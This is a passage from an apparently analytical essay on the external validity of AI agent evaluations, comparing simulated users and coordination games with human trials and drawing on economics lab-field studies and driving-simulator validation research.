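Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar experiment with tau-bench's shopping tasks and people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent was GPT-4o, a much older model than GPT-5.2. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate on the full set of tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer who compares a new agent's score with an old agent's score from a different simulator could therefore mistake the effect of the simulator for an improvement in the agent.

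For the tests with people, the researchers chose three tasks from each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had always completed. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%, compared with 45.2% with Americans. These averages are fairly close only because larger errors cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of Americans on the tasks with a simulated success rate of 0%, and with 39.0% on those with a rate of 60%. Some of the gap on the 0% tasks is probably an artefact, since an agent can fail a task five times in a row partly through bad luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the gap on the 60% tasks.

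The simulator was also a better stand-in for some Americans than for others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between simulated and human success, measured at each level and then averaged, was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer who relied on the simulator would not learn that the agent worked less well for some customers. The simulator might also miss the main advantage of another agent that handled different dialects better.

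### Simulated patients

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and human users in a randomised trial. In the trial, 1,298 people in the United Kingdom received descriptions of medical problems drawn from ten scenarios, such as a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used an AI assistant (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a web search or their own knowledge.

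Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right course of action no more often than the control group, and they were significantly worse at naming relevant conditions. Information got lost in both directions. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations or slightly more, but people often left it out of their answers.

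The researchers also replaced the people with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than people, identifying conditions correctly 60.7% of the time and choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time. Their results also varied much less than people's. Ten simulated patients chose a course of action for each combination of model and scenario, and in 26 of the 30 combinations they were either all right or all wrong.

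To see whether simulated accuracy predicted human accuracy, the researchers fitted a line for each model across the ten scenarios:

$$\text{human accuracy} = a + b \times \text{simulated accuracy}.$$

The slope $b$ is the number of percentage points by which human accuracy rises, on average, when simulated accuracy is one point higher. They obtained these slopes:

| Model | Course of action | Relevant conditions |
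|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The slope can be below 1 even when simulated patients and people rank the scenarios in the same order of difficulty. If simulated patients' accuracy ran from 0 to 100% and people's from 30 to 60%, the slope would be about 0.3 even if both found the same scenarios hard. The slopes for the course of action are therefore compatible with simulated accuracy predicting the order moderately well or hardly at all. The slopes for conditions suggest that simulated accuracy was useless for predicting people's accuracy, although the margins of error are wide.

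The trial shows that the simulation was bad at predicting which medical problems people would struggle with. It doesn't show whether simulation can predict which model will work best with people, because each slope compares scenarios within one model. A line across the three models would have had only three points. If its slope were also near zero, a model that led by 20 points in simulation would have an expected lead of about zero with people, and a developer might as well choose a model at random as by its simulated score.

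All three models are now old, and the researchers collected the human data between August and October 2024. A current model might be better at asking people about symptoms they leave out. Bean, Payne and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with current models and simulated patients.

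More recent work on simulated patients has often focused on how realistic they seem. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and Muttreja (2026) found that people struggled to tell GPT-4o's replies from a human's, though the human replies varied more in emotion. Realism is useful for training doctors, but it doesn't show that an assistant would succeed with real patients, because a natural-sounding reply can still include a symptom that a real patient would have forgotten to mention.

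Simulators let researchers vary one thing at a time. *VeriSim* (2026), for example, measures how medical models cope when simulated patients communicate less clearly. Qwen-2.5-72B's score fell from 84.5 to 69.2, Llama-3.1-70B's from 82.1 to 65.5, Llama-3.1-8B's from 61.8 to 40.2 and Mistral-7B's from 58.0 to 33.5. Scores depended heavily on the patient, but the four models' ranking did not change. That is reassuring for someone choosing between a large model and a small one, though two models as close as the top pair could more easily switch places. The less clear patients were also simulated, so the study doesn't show whether the ranking would hold with real ones.

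### Ranking assistants with simulated users

Direct evidence on whether simulators rank assistants in the same order as people requires both to judge several assistants. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four assistants side by side without knowing which was which. Two had additional training on people's preferences, one on the pooled preferences of many people and the other with an adjustment for each participant. The third was an ordinary model. The fourth was either that model or a larger version, chosen at random for each participant, with a description of the participant in its instructions.

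The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant, based on a profile and the participant's own account of what they wanted from AI. In one version, the simulated participant held its own conversations before ranking the assistants. In another, it ranked the conversations that the real participant had held. The researchers used the rankings to estimate how strongly each group preferred each assistant. The simulated estimates correlated with the human estimates at 0.98 in the first version and 0.99 in the second.

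These correlations are impressive, but they are based on only four assistants. The version with the higher correlation also swapped the top two, though this would have mattered very little to a developer because people barely distinguished between them. The result supports using simulators to separate good assistants from bad ones, but it is little evidence that they can detect small improvements.

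People and simulators may also have agreed because both preferred longer answers, to about the same extent. The first answers of the two specially trained assistants averaged 355 characters, the ordinary model's 306 and the fourth assistant's 262. Ranking the assistants by answer length would therefore have given almost the same order as asking people. An agent that has to process a refund or share a kitchen can't satisfy its users just by writing more, so people and simulators might not agree on such tasks.

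Simulators did much worse at predicting what a particular person would like. They picked the participant's favourite 32.3% of the time after holding their own conversations and 40.1% of the time after reading the participant's conversations. Random choice would give 25%. People's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time, well above both simulator results.

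A simulated group can come close to people's average cooperation and still contain too few unusual individuals. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game in which each player gains by exploiting cooperative neighbours. From nine models, they chose the one whose average cooperation was closest to people's. In one version of the game, its players cooperated 29% of the time and people 37%. But cooperation rates varied less among the model's players, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for people. An assistant tested only with such a group would rarely encounter a very stubborn or very trusting user.

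Simulators do better when they have more information about the people they represent. *SimulatorArena* (2025) draws on 909 conversations in which people used an assistant for maths tutoring or to write a document. Simulators that knew the user's background and writing style reached a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings on both tasks. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that, on the same conversations, simulators trained to infer users' unstated reactions agreed with human ratings better than simulators that were only given instructions.

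### The case for simulators

Human tests are usually too small to separate good agents. In the 2022 Hanabi study, the new agent outscored the baseline by 0.45 points with 56 testers. Individual scores varied so much that the lead would exceed two standard errors only if it held over about 3,600 games with each agent. The researchers gave each tester a gift card worth at least $40, so recruiting 3,600 testers would cost at least $144,000. Simulated partners can play that many games overnight, and another laboratory can repeat the test with the same partners.

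Playing more games doesn't remove a bias in the simulated partner. If the partner never learns, a million games will only measure more precisely how well an agent does with that kind of partner. Simulated partners are therefore most useful when the expected differences are large compared with the likely bias, or for finding faults. If an agent freezes when a simulated customer gives the wrong order number, a developer can check whether that is a bug without knowing how often real customers make the mistake. Despite their criticisms, Zhou and colleagues recommend simulators for fast experiments and broad comparisons, with separate tests on people for claims about real users.

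Training with simulated users can also produce improvements that human testers notice. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) trained an assistant on simulated patients to conduct a first psychiatric interview. Psychiatrists then acted as patients and compared it with the original model. The trained assistant met 82.0% of the items on a checklist of good communication, more than the original did. It invented clinical details in 1 of 60 interviews, compared with 5 of 60 for the original, but a difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.22). It also scored higher on a second questionnaire, though not significantly.

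This is evidence about the effect of a change, and it favours simulators because an improvement that researchers made entirely in simulation at least partly carried over to people. But those people were psychiatrists who know what a useful answer sounds like, and none of them was seeking help. The customers in tau-bench and the patients in the medical trial were also playing roles, with no refund or illness of their own at stake.

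## Whether people behave in a game as they do outside it

Even a test with real people relies on the fourth premise, that people behave in a game as they do outside it. Economists have debated this for about twenty years, because they also pay volunteers to play simple games and draw conclusions about markets and workplaces from the results.

A typical example is the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split some money with a second player, who has no say. Many players give part of it away to a stranger they will never meet, which some economists took as evidence that concern for others matters in a wide range of real settings. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World*, argued that the laboratory itself might be producing much of this generosity. (This is the same List who was urging economists in 2026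 not to give up on laboratory experiments.)

### Why the laboratory might change behaviour

Levitt and List write the value of an action $a$ to person $i$ as

$$U_i(a,v,n,s) = M_i(a,v,n,s) + W_i(a,v).$$

$W_i$ is the effect on the person's wealth, which depends on the stakes $v$. $M_i$ is the moral cost or benefit, which also depends on $n$, the strength of the social norm against the action, and $s$, how closely other people are watching. If the laboratory raises $s$, people will behave better there than elsewhere. If a choice has no moral side, $M_i$ drops out and people choose the action that most increases their wealth.

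In Overcooked, both players get the same points, so a person gains nothing by cheating the partner. Levitt and List say their concerns matter most in games with a strong moral component, so their model gives less reason to distrust Overcooked than to distrust the dictator game. But people playing with an agent make other choices that could depend on the setting, such as how long to put up with a partner that keeps blocking the way, or whether to try to work out what it is doing.

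The most striking evidence in their paper is about how people act when they are watched. List had experienced sports card dealers play a laboratory game in which a buyer offers a price and the seller then chooses the quality of the goods. Sellers gave better quality to buyers who offered more, though no rule required it, and they still did so when the goods were real baseball cards. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show, where the dealers didn't know anyone was recording them. At the show, offering more had little effect on quality unless the buyer could get the card checked and might come back.

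An Overcooked player knows that researchers are recording the game, so they may be more patient with a clumsy agent. Employees are watched too, but a manager is more likely to look at how many orders went out than at how well someone got on with the software. That could make people less patient with an agent, since time spent accommodating it lowers their measured output.

Anonymity may also affect how people behave. In one dictator experiment, 22 of 48 people gave away at least $3 of their $10. When the researchers couldn't tell who had given what, only 12 of 77 did, though Levitt and List mention two other studies that cast doubt on this result. Online Overcooked players are fairly anonymous, because researchers usually know them only by an ID number, so being identifiable probably distorts an online session less than one in a university laboratory. Work differs from both because colleagues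 often know who was responsible when something goes wrong.

People also bring their own context to a game. Researchers who ran the same economic games in 15 small-scale societies found large differences in how people played. The Orma of Kenya saw that one game resembled the *harambee*, a local collection to build things like roads and schools, and gave generously. Levitt and List conclude that participants may not be playing the game the experimenter intends. The players who ignored the soup in Carroll and colleagues' study are an example.

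With AI, the context includes whom the system is acting for. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, ran two experiments with 2,658 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated how socially appropriate various decisions were, and earned a bonus for matching the most common answer. They rated splits of money in the dictator game as less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a person did. In a version where the second player can refuse the offer, they rated refusal as more appropriate when the offer came from a language model than from a person. The experiments measured judgements about behaviour rather than behaviour itself, but the results suggest that workers could resent an AI system acting for their employer or a customer for doing something they would forgive in an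 AI partner in Overcooked that represents nobody.

The evidence is mixed on whether higher stakes change how people behave in games. In one study, raising the amount to be split in a dictator game from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40% to 20%, but another found no noticeable difference between $10 and $40. An Overcooked player typically has a few dollars to gain. Someone whose AI system could send a customer the wrong medicine has far more at stake, and is likely to check the system's work more carefully and stop using it sooner after a mistake.

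Experiments rely on volunteers, who may behave differently from people who decline to take part. Some card dealers turned down List's invitation to the laboratory and then, without knowing it, took part at the card show. They gave buyers somewhat worse value than the dealers who had accepted, although the groups were too small for the difference to be significant. People who sign up to play a game with an AI agent are presumably more curious about AI than average, or at least like games. At work, an employer may require people who like neither to use the system. Siu and colleagues found that experienced Hanabi players disliked an agent that novices didn't mind, which suggests that who takes part could matter a lot.

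Finally, experiments are short and limit people's choices. In one variant of the dictator game, some participants who would have shared money paid to avoid playing. Participants in Overcooked experiments normally can't avoid their assigned agent. In a field experiment, workers who received an unexpected pay rise worked harder for the first few hours, but not over the following days. Goodwill towards a new AI system could fade similarly, and a session of a few minutes would measure only the initial goodwill.

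Some of these factors may instead make a game understate how well people cooperate outside it. Levitt and List point out that laboratory players are usually strangers who can hardly communicate, and that friends or close colleagues may be much more cooperative. Long experience with one AI system could likewise make people more cooperative with it.

### The same people in both places

A more direct test is to observe the same people in a game and outside it. *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) reports such a test with volunteers in London. According to the study's 2015 working paper, 363 people signed up for three laboratory sessions in one week. In the second session, they played seven short games about sharing, trust and contributing to a common fund, which produced eight kinds of decision. In the third, they did an unrelated task and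 received £30 in notes and coins, so that everyone had change.

On the way out, each participant met a research assistant in one of five situations. The assistant asked for help carrying two boxes (88% helped), asked to borrow a phone (70% lent it), or collected money for a children's charity (58% gave), an environmental charity (33%) or the laboratory's own research (50%). Participants had no reason to think this was part of the study.

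The experiment compared people's behaviour in eight decisions with the same people's behaviour in five situations outside the experiment, giving 40 correlations. Only one was statistically significant, and none was after a correction for the number of tests, according to a summary by the London School of Economics (LSE), where the experiment took place. Chance alone would be expected to produce about two significant results in 40 tests.

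The study could easily have missed weak correlations, though. Each situation had only 44 to 73 people with usable data, and four of the eight decisions came from only half of them. If every true correlation had been 0.14, only about five or six of the 40 would have reached significance. The correlations could therefore be weak, but if they were strong, it would be hard to explain why only one was significant.

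Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez reviewed earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.14 between behavior in lab games and behavior in the field. Of the correlations reported in those studies, 39.7% were statistically significant. A correlation of 0.14 means that people's behavior in a game accounts for about 2% of the variation in their behavior outside it. The true average may be lower, because researchers are more likely to publish when they find a correlation.

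People were more consistent from one game to another. About two-thirds of the correlations between decisions in different games were significant, and a few exceeded 0.4. Part of the reason is that these comparisons included many more people, so weaker correlations could reach significance. Still, comparing a coordination game with other games is not enough to validate it, because games can be consistent with one another without predicting what happens outside them.

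### Making the game more like the field

The games may have predicted so little because they lacked the features that matter when someone is asked in person for a donation. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, tested this idea by changing the dictator game step by step until it resembled a real request for a donation.

The researchers recruited 440 people from a university's participant pool. A few days after playing, the participants came back for an unrelated session and received €15 in small notes and coins. As they left through a campus square, an assistant with a bucket asked them to give to a well-known charity. A few weeks later, they received an email about volunteering that seemed unconnected with the experiment, and the researchers recorded how far they followed its links.

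The four games were:

1. the standard dictator game, in which participants decide how much of €5 to give to another participant
2. the same decision with a charity as the recipient (a different charity from the one in the square)
3. the same as game 2, except that participants first earn the €5 by typing in strings of characters
4. the same as game 3, except that participants receive the money (€4.90) in coins and meet an assistant with a bucket at the laboratory door.

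One group played the first two games, and separate groups played the third and fourth, with about 100 people in each group completing the study. These are the correlations between what people gave in the game and what they did later:

| Game | Donation in the square | Interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard game | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 2. Charity as recipient | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 3. Earned money | 0.58 | −0.04 |
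| 4. Request in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.65 is very high for two separate pieces of behaviour. The fourth game explained 43% of the variation in donations, compared with 4% for the standard game. Most of the improvement came from having people play with money they had earned. People who gave nothing in the square had given charity an average of €1.96 of the experimenter's money in game 2. The last step, asking in person, added only 0.07 to the correlation, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

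Playing the games doesn't seem to have changed what people did later, since control groups who hadn't played gave similar amounts in the square. None of the changes to the game helped to predict interest in volunteering, and the two most realistic versions predicted it slightly worse than the standard one. Giving in the square and interest in volunteering were almost uncorrelated (0.02, among 366 people), so it is unfair to fault the games for failing to predict both.

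For AI, this suggests that a game designed around a particular job could predict people's behaviour in that job much better than Overcooked does, and still be useless for the next job. It also suggests that cosmetic realism is a poor place to start. Replacing the onions with parcels would make Overcooked look more like a warehouse, but letting people keep the time they save, or lose money when the agent drops something, might do more to make them behave as they would in one. (The experiment was about donations, so this is an extrapolation.)

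Wang and Navarro-Martinez think games without context are still useful because, although they predict specific acts badly, they can correlate fairly well with a measure that combines many kinds of behaviour. Similarly, a coordination game might predict how people treat AI systems on average, across many jobs, better than it predicts how they treat one system in one job.

### The case for the laboratory

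Colin Camerer replied to Levitt and List factor by factor. As Kessler and Vesterlund summarise the reply, Camerer thinks that these features of the laboratory affect behaviour less than Levitt and List suggest, and that experimenters can change most of them when a particular application matters. Camerer also sees no evidence that experiments designed to mirror a particular setting fail to generalise to it. The later result of 0.65 fits that claim well, but the claim gives limited support for generalising from Overcooked, because nobody designed its kitchens to mirror a particular job.

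List, Levitt's coauthor, was not persuaded. In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, he and Al-Ubaydli answered that nobody could draw strong conclusions until more field experiments had connected the laboratory with the settings of interest.

Kessler and Vesterlund think the two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Levitt and List accept that the direction of a laboratory result will probably hold outside the laboratory even where its size does not. Kessler and Vesterlund go further, saying they know of no evidence that the debated differences between the laboratory and the outside world reverse the direction of an effect. That would support using coordination games to rank agents, since a ranking of two agents depends only on the direction of the difference between them.

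Their own examples show why a developer should still be careful. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until someone accepts it. In a sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one secret offer. Sealed bids raised more money in laboratory experiments, but Dutch auctions raised more in a field experiment. A later laboratory study reproduced both results by changing how fast the price fell. In the original laboratory experiments, it fell by 0.75 to 2% of its maximum every second, whereas in the field it fell by about 5% a day.

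In another case, theory and laboratory experiments favoured charity auctions in which every bidder pays, including the losers. In the field, these auctions raised less than other kinds because potential donors stayed away, which laboratory participants could not do.

Kessler and Vesterlund attribute both reversals to the omission of an important feature of the situation, not to laboratory methods. That distinction helps an economist who wants to improve a theory more than someone who has already chosen the wrong auction. The second case also looks much like one of Levitt and List's own factors, the limits on what participants may do. Given this case and the changes of sign that *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* found in social psychology, the claim that effects keep their direction outside the laboratory seems too strong.

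Both reversals have parallels in Overcooked. The game is timed, so it may favour an agent that acts quickly over one that would be the better partner if people had time to think. Players who find an agent annoying also can't avoid it the way the donors avoided the auctions.

### From generosity to coordination

Most of this evidence concerns generosity rather than coordination. In the common-fund game that Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez used, the experimenter doubles whatever four players put in and divides it equally among them. A player gets back only 50 pence of each pound they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing. In Overcooked, even a selfish player wants the soup served, so people could be much less generous outside the laboratory and still coordinate just as well.

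The economists' closest equivalent to Overcooked is the weakest-link game, also called the minimum-effort game. Each player $i$ privately chooses an effort level $e_i$, and receives

$$\pi_i = a \min(e_1, \dots, e_n) - b\,e_i, \qquad a > b > 0.$$

The team's result depends on whoever tries least, as when a plane can't leave until the slowest ground crew has finished. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, everyone gets 7 if all players choose an effort of 7, but only 1 if they all choose 1. If one player chooses 1 while the rest choose 7, the rest lose 5 each. No player gains by betraying the others, but each has reason to worry that someone else will choose a low effort. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez did not include this game, and few studies, if any, seem to have followed the same people from it into their jobs.

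There is better evidence on a neighbouring question, which is how much a person's output at work depends on a co-worker's. Economists have measured this in jobs as different as picking fruit, scanning groceries and treating patients, and in laboratory tasks designed to resemble work. If $\hat\gamma_i$ is the estimate from study $i$, one can write

$$\hat\gamma_i = \gamma + \lambda_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

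where $\gamma$ is the average effect, $\lambda_i$ is the amount by which the true effect in that setting differs from the average, and $\varepsilon_i$ is sampling error. A value of 0.12 for $\gamma$ means roughly that a person's output rises by 1.2% when a co-worker's rises by 10%.

Eleven laboratory studies give an average effect of 0.148 (standard error 0.055), and 23 field studies give 0.107 (standard error 0.038). Chance could easily produce a difference this large (p = 0.55). The true effects also vary about as much among laboratory studies as among workplaces. In this case, laboratory studies seem to get even the size of the average effect about right, which is a stricter standard than Kessler and Vesterlund set.

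However, the results are compatible with the laboratory effect being larger than the field effect by as much as 0.17, which is more than the field effect itself. The effect also varies widely between settings. The $\lambda_i$ have a standard deviation of about 0.16, so even if the average were known exactly, an effect anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4 would be unsurprising in a particular workplace.

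The effect is stronger where part of people's pay depends on the team's output, as it does in Overcooked. Laboratory and field results appear similar here too, though the comparison is very imprecise. This is probably the most encouraging evidence for the fourth premise, but it concerns how hard people work beside one another and is little evidence of whether they can coordinate their actions. The co-workers were also human, and part of the effect may come from fear of what a colleague will think, which an AI partner may not inspire.

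### Ranking people and ranking agents

The low lab-field correlations look alarming for coordination games, but they answer a different question from the one a developer asks. They compare people, and test whether someone who gives more than others in a game also gives more than others outside it. A benchmark compares agents. In the simplest case, the result $Y_{pa}$ when person $p$ works with agent $a$ is

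$$Y_{pa} = \theta_p + \alpha_a,$$

where $\theta_p$ is the person's contribution and $\alpha_a$ is the agent's. A lab-field correlation depends on whether the $\theta$s keep their order from the game to work. The choice of an agent depends on whether the $\alpha$s do.

Suppose that four people each work with agents A and B, first in Overcooked and then in a warehouse (the numbers are invented):

| Person | Soups with A | Soups with B | Orders packed with A | Orders packed with B |
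|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 25 | 20 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 45 | 40 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 35 | 30 |

With either agent, the number of soups people make has zero correlation with the number of orders they pack, even though A is the better partner for all four people in both the game and the warehouse. Conversely, if the best cooks had also been the best packers, the correlation could have been perfect even if A had slowed all four down in the warehouse.

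Averages are also easier to predict than individuals. Whether someone gives €2 or €3 on a particular afternoon depends partly on mood and accident, which pushes a lab-field correlation towards zero. If $r$ is the correlation between two underlying tendencies, and $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements (the share of the variation in each that isn't noise), the correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

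$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{R_x R_y}.$$

If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.28 would appear as 0.14. Measurement noise affects an agent's average score over 40 people much less.

The correlations across people do matter when a game is used to match agents to individuals. For example, an employer might have each worker play with several agents for ten minutes, then assign each worker the agent that suited them best. This works only if differences between people carry over from the game to the job, and the evidence from economics is discouraging.

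For choosing one agent for everybody, the danger is a general shift in how people behave. Suppose that agent A pushes ahead when it meets a person in a narrow aisle, and agent B waits. A completes 10 orders an hour with people who always give way and 2 with people who never do, while B completes 7 with either. If people give way in a share $q$ of encounters, and A's output changes in proportion, A completes

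$$10q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 8q$$

orders an hour, which is better than B only if $q$ is above 62.5%. Patient volunteers who give way 80% of the time would make A look better, with 8.4 orders to B's 7. Busy workers who give way half the time would get 6 from A and still 7 from B.

The card dealers show that average generosity can shift this much when people leave the laboratory. Nobody seems to have measured whether people's willingness to give way to an AI agent shifts in the same way. The risk is smaller when one agent has a large lead. If B completed only 3 orders an hour, A would stay ahead unless people gave way less than one time in eight.

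## What driving simulators show about leaving things out

Any game leaves out most of what happens at work, and the fifth premise is that these omissions don't change which agent is better. Nobody seems to have tested this directly for coordination games. Driving researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades, because a driving simulator leaves out the danger, many of the physical forces and much of the traffic. *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* (Groeger and Murphy, 2020) dates the first simulator to 1934. Since then, many studies have compared driving in a simulator with driving a real car to see what difference the omissions make.

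### Comparing a simulator with the road

In a typical validation study, researchers compare how the same people drive in a simulator and on the road, or how people drive on a real road and on a virtual copy of it. They measure speed, lane position, braking and errors. *A validation study of driving errors using a driving simulator* (Meuleners and Fraser, 2015) compared how well 47 Australians checked their mirrors, kept a steady speed and obeyed stop signs on a set route in the simulator and on the road. Emergencies are harder to compare, because a real one could hurt someone. *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations* (Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues, 2021) tested 41 drivers by sending a gym ball one metre wide across their path, in a simulator and in a real car on a track.

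These comparisons show whether people drive the same way in a simulator and a real car. To find out whether the simulator correctly shows the effect of something, researchers have to vary it in both. *Beyond Basics*, a study of how well a simulator reproduces a real vehicle's movements, gives the example of testing people sober and drunk. Suppose, using invented figures, that sober drivers stray 25 cm from the middle of the lane in the simulator and drunk drivers 35 cm, compared with 15 cm and 20 cm in a real car. The simulator exaggerates how much people stray, but correctly shows that alcohol makes them stray more.

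If $S_1$ and $S_0$ are the simulator's results with and without alcohol, and $R_1$ and $R_0$ are the real ones, the omissions distort the effect by

$$D = (S_1 - S_0) - (R_1 - R_0).$$

Here $D$ is 5 cm. Anything that adds the same amount to both simulator results cancels out. The simulator shows an effect of 10 cm, and it gets the direction right as long as $D$ is smaller than that. The fifth premise requires much the same of a game, with two agents in place of drunk and sober drivers. Whatever the game leaves out must not set the leading agent back, relative to the other agent, by more than its lead in the game.

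Simulators often fail even the looser standard. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, 2019) examined 44 studies that compared simulated driving directly with driving on a road. The simulator achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of them and neither in a third. The studies differed in their equipment, measures and even what they counted as real-world driving, so these shares are not the odds that a particular simulator result will hold.

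The errors can be large. In *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle*, drivers left their lane 0.48 times a minute in the simulator and 0.19 times a minute on the road. An examiner who applied the standard for real trucks to the simulator would fail people who drive well on the road.

A consistent error is less of a problem, because researchers can correct for it. Research for the U.S. Department of Transportation found that a simulator's configuration affects the difference between simulated and real driving speeds, and that a statistical model can estimate the adjustment. But fitting such a model requires measurements from real roads, and a similar correction for Overcooked would require results from a workplace.

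For some purposes, no correction is necessary. In *Driving simulator for road safety design*, Meocci, Terrosi and colleagues (2024) found relative validity overall but absolute validity on only some stretches of road. They consider this good enough for a preliminary check of whether a proposed safety measure works, which concerns the effect of a change.

More realistic equipment isn't a reliable remedy, since Wynne and colleagues found no straightforward relationship between a simulator's realism and its validity. Each measure may depend on a few features, in which case money spent on others would be wasted. For example, detailed scenery may do little for a test of braking if drivers can't feel the car slow down. Similarly, in the donation experiments in economics, letting people play with money they had earned improved the prediction far more than having someone ask for the donation in person.

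### Why finding no difference proves little

Researchers often conclude that a simulator has absolute validity because they found no statistically significant difference between driving in it and driving on the road. Meuleners and Fraser found no significant difference in mirror checking, speed at intersections and several other measures, and they describe this as early support for the simulator's relative validity. But Groeger and Murphy point out that a small study can miss a real difference.

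Suppose that people drive 4 km/h faster in a simulator than on the road, on average, and that the difference varies between individuals with a standard deviation $s$ of 10 km/h. The standard error of the average difference in a study of $n$ drivers is

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 16 drivers, the standard error is 2.5 km/h, and the study would find a significant difference only about a third of the time. With 100 drivers, it is 1 km/h, and the study would almost always find one. If "no significant difference" counts as validation, this simulator is more likely to pass when fewer people are tested.

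A better method is to decide in advance how big a difference would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Suppose the limit is 5 km/h and the observed difference is 1 km/h. With 16 drivers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4.3 to 6.3 km/h, so a difference that matters is still possible. With 100 drivers, it runs from about −1 to 3 km/h, so the simulator passes because the whole interval is within the limit.

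The same mistake is easy to make with games. If 40 people work with an agent in a game and in a warehouse, the agent's lead over its rival could shrink by half or disappear in the warehouse without the difference being statistically significant.

### Two simulators that agree with each other

Groeger and Murphy had 30 people complete three drives of about half an hour each. One drive used a simulator built around a full-sized car, and another used a desk simulator with three screens, pedals and a steering wheel. Both simulators ran the same software and presented the same seven tasks, which included following a car, taking bends and reacting when a pedestrian stepped into the road. The third drive was on real roads with a professional assessor, who recorded faults under the rules of the Irish driving test.

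The two simulators mostly gave similar results, with some exceptions. For example, people took 0.84 seconds to respond to brake lights at the desk and 0.96 seconds in the full-sized car. Drivers who did well overall in one simulator also tended to do well in the other, with a correlation of 0.63. But overall performance barely correlated with the number of faults on the road, at 0.05 for the desk simulator and 0.11 for the full-sized car. Eleven of the 30 drivers made a fault dangerous enough to fail the driving test, and neither simulator showed a significant difference between them and the rest.

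This result also comes from a small sample of 30 drivers, so a true correlation of 0.4 could easily appear as 0.05 or 0.11. The simulators measured things like reaction times and steering, while the assessor counted faults, so part of the mismatch may come from the difference in scoring.

Costello, Barco and colleagues dealt with the second problem in *Older adult driving performance assessed under simulated and on-road conditions* by using the same error-recording system in the simulator and on the road. They tested 61 people aged 66 to 92 and still found only modest evidence that performance in the two settings corresponded. *The Drives for Driving Simulation*, an overview of earlier reviews, gives a more favourable picture. Most of the reviews that addressed the question reported that simulator performance was associated with road-test performance or predicted it, though several also reported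 a lack of good data. Groeger and Murphy's near-zero correlations are therefore probably at the low end of the published results.

Even so, the agreement between their two simulators was poor evidence about real driving. Both simulators ran the same software, so they left out the same things. Someone who is good at judging distances on a screen, or who stays calm because nothing can go wrong, would do well in both. AI benchmarks can agree for the same reason. An agent that comes first in both Overcooked and Hanabi may just be good at short games with fixed rules and no conversation. A second benchmark confirms the first better if it leaves out different things.

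Groeger and Murphy's results also bear on the second premise, that skill carries over to other tasks. Only about 15% of the correlations between different tasks in the same simulator remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. People who were good at changing lanes were not reliably good at avoiding pedestrians. Groeger and Murphy conclude that driving consists of many largely separate skills, which people learn by practising very similar situations. If cooperation is like that, an agent's skill at sharing a kitchen may help little in a different job.

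All these correlations compare drivers. Like the lab-field correlations in economics, they are therefore more relevant to choosing people than to choosing agents. Groeger and Murphy varied the difficulty of the tasks only in the simulators, so their study can't show whether a change that makes driving harder in a simulator would also make it harder on the road.

### Taking back control from a car

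The closest comparisons to human-AI cooperation involve cars that drive themselves and then ask the driver to take over. In *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, Eriksson (2017) studied these handovers in a simulator and then in a Tesla on English motorways. Eriksson matched each of the twelve Tesla drivers with a simulator participant of the same sex and similar age and experience. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a recorded voice asked the Tesla drivers to take control or told them that automation was available. They could wait until they felt it was safe.

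| | Simulator, median | Road, median | Simulator, slowest | Road, slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking back control | 4.56 s | 3.08 s | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |
| Handing over control | 4.20 s | 3.18 s | 23.88 s | 25.16 s |

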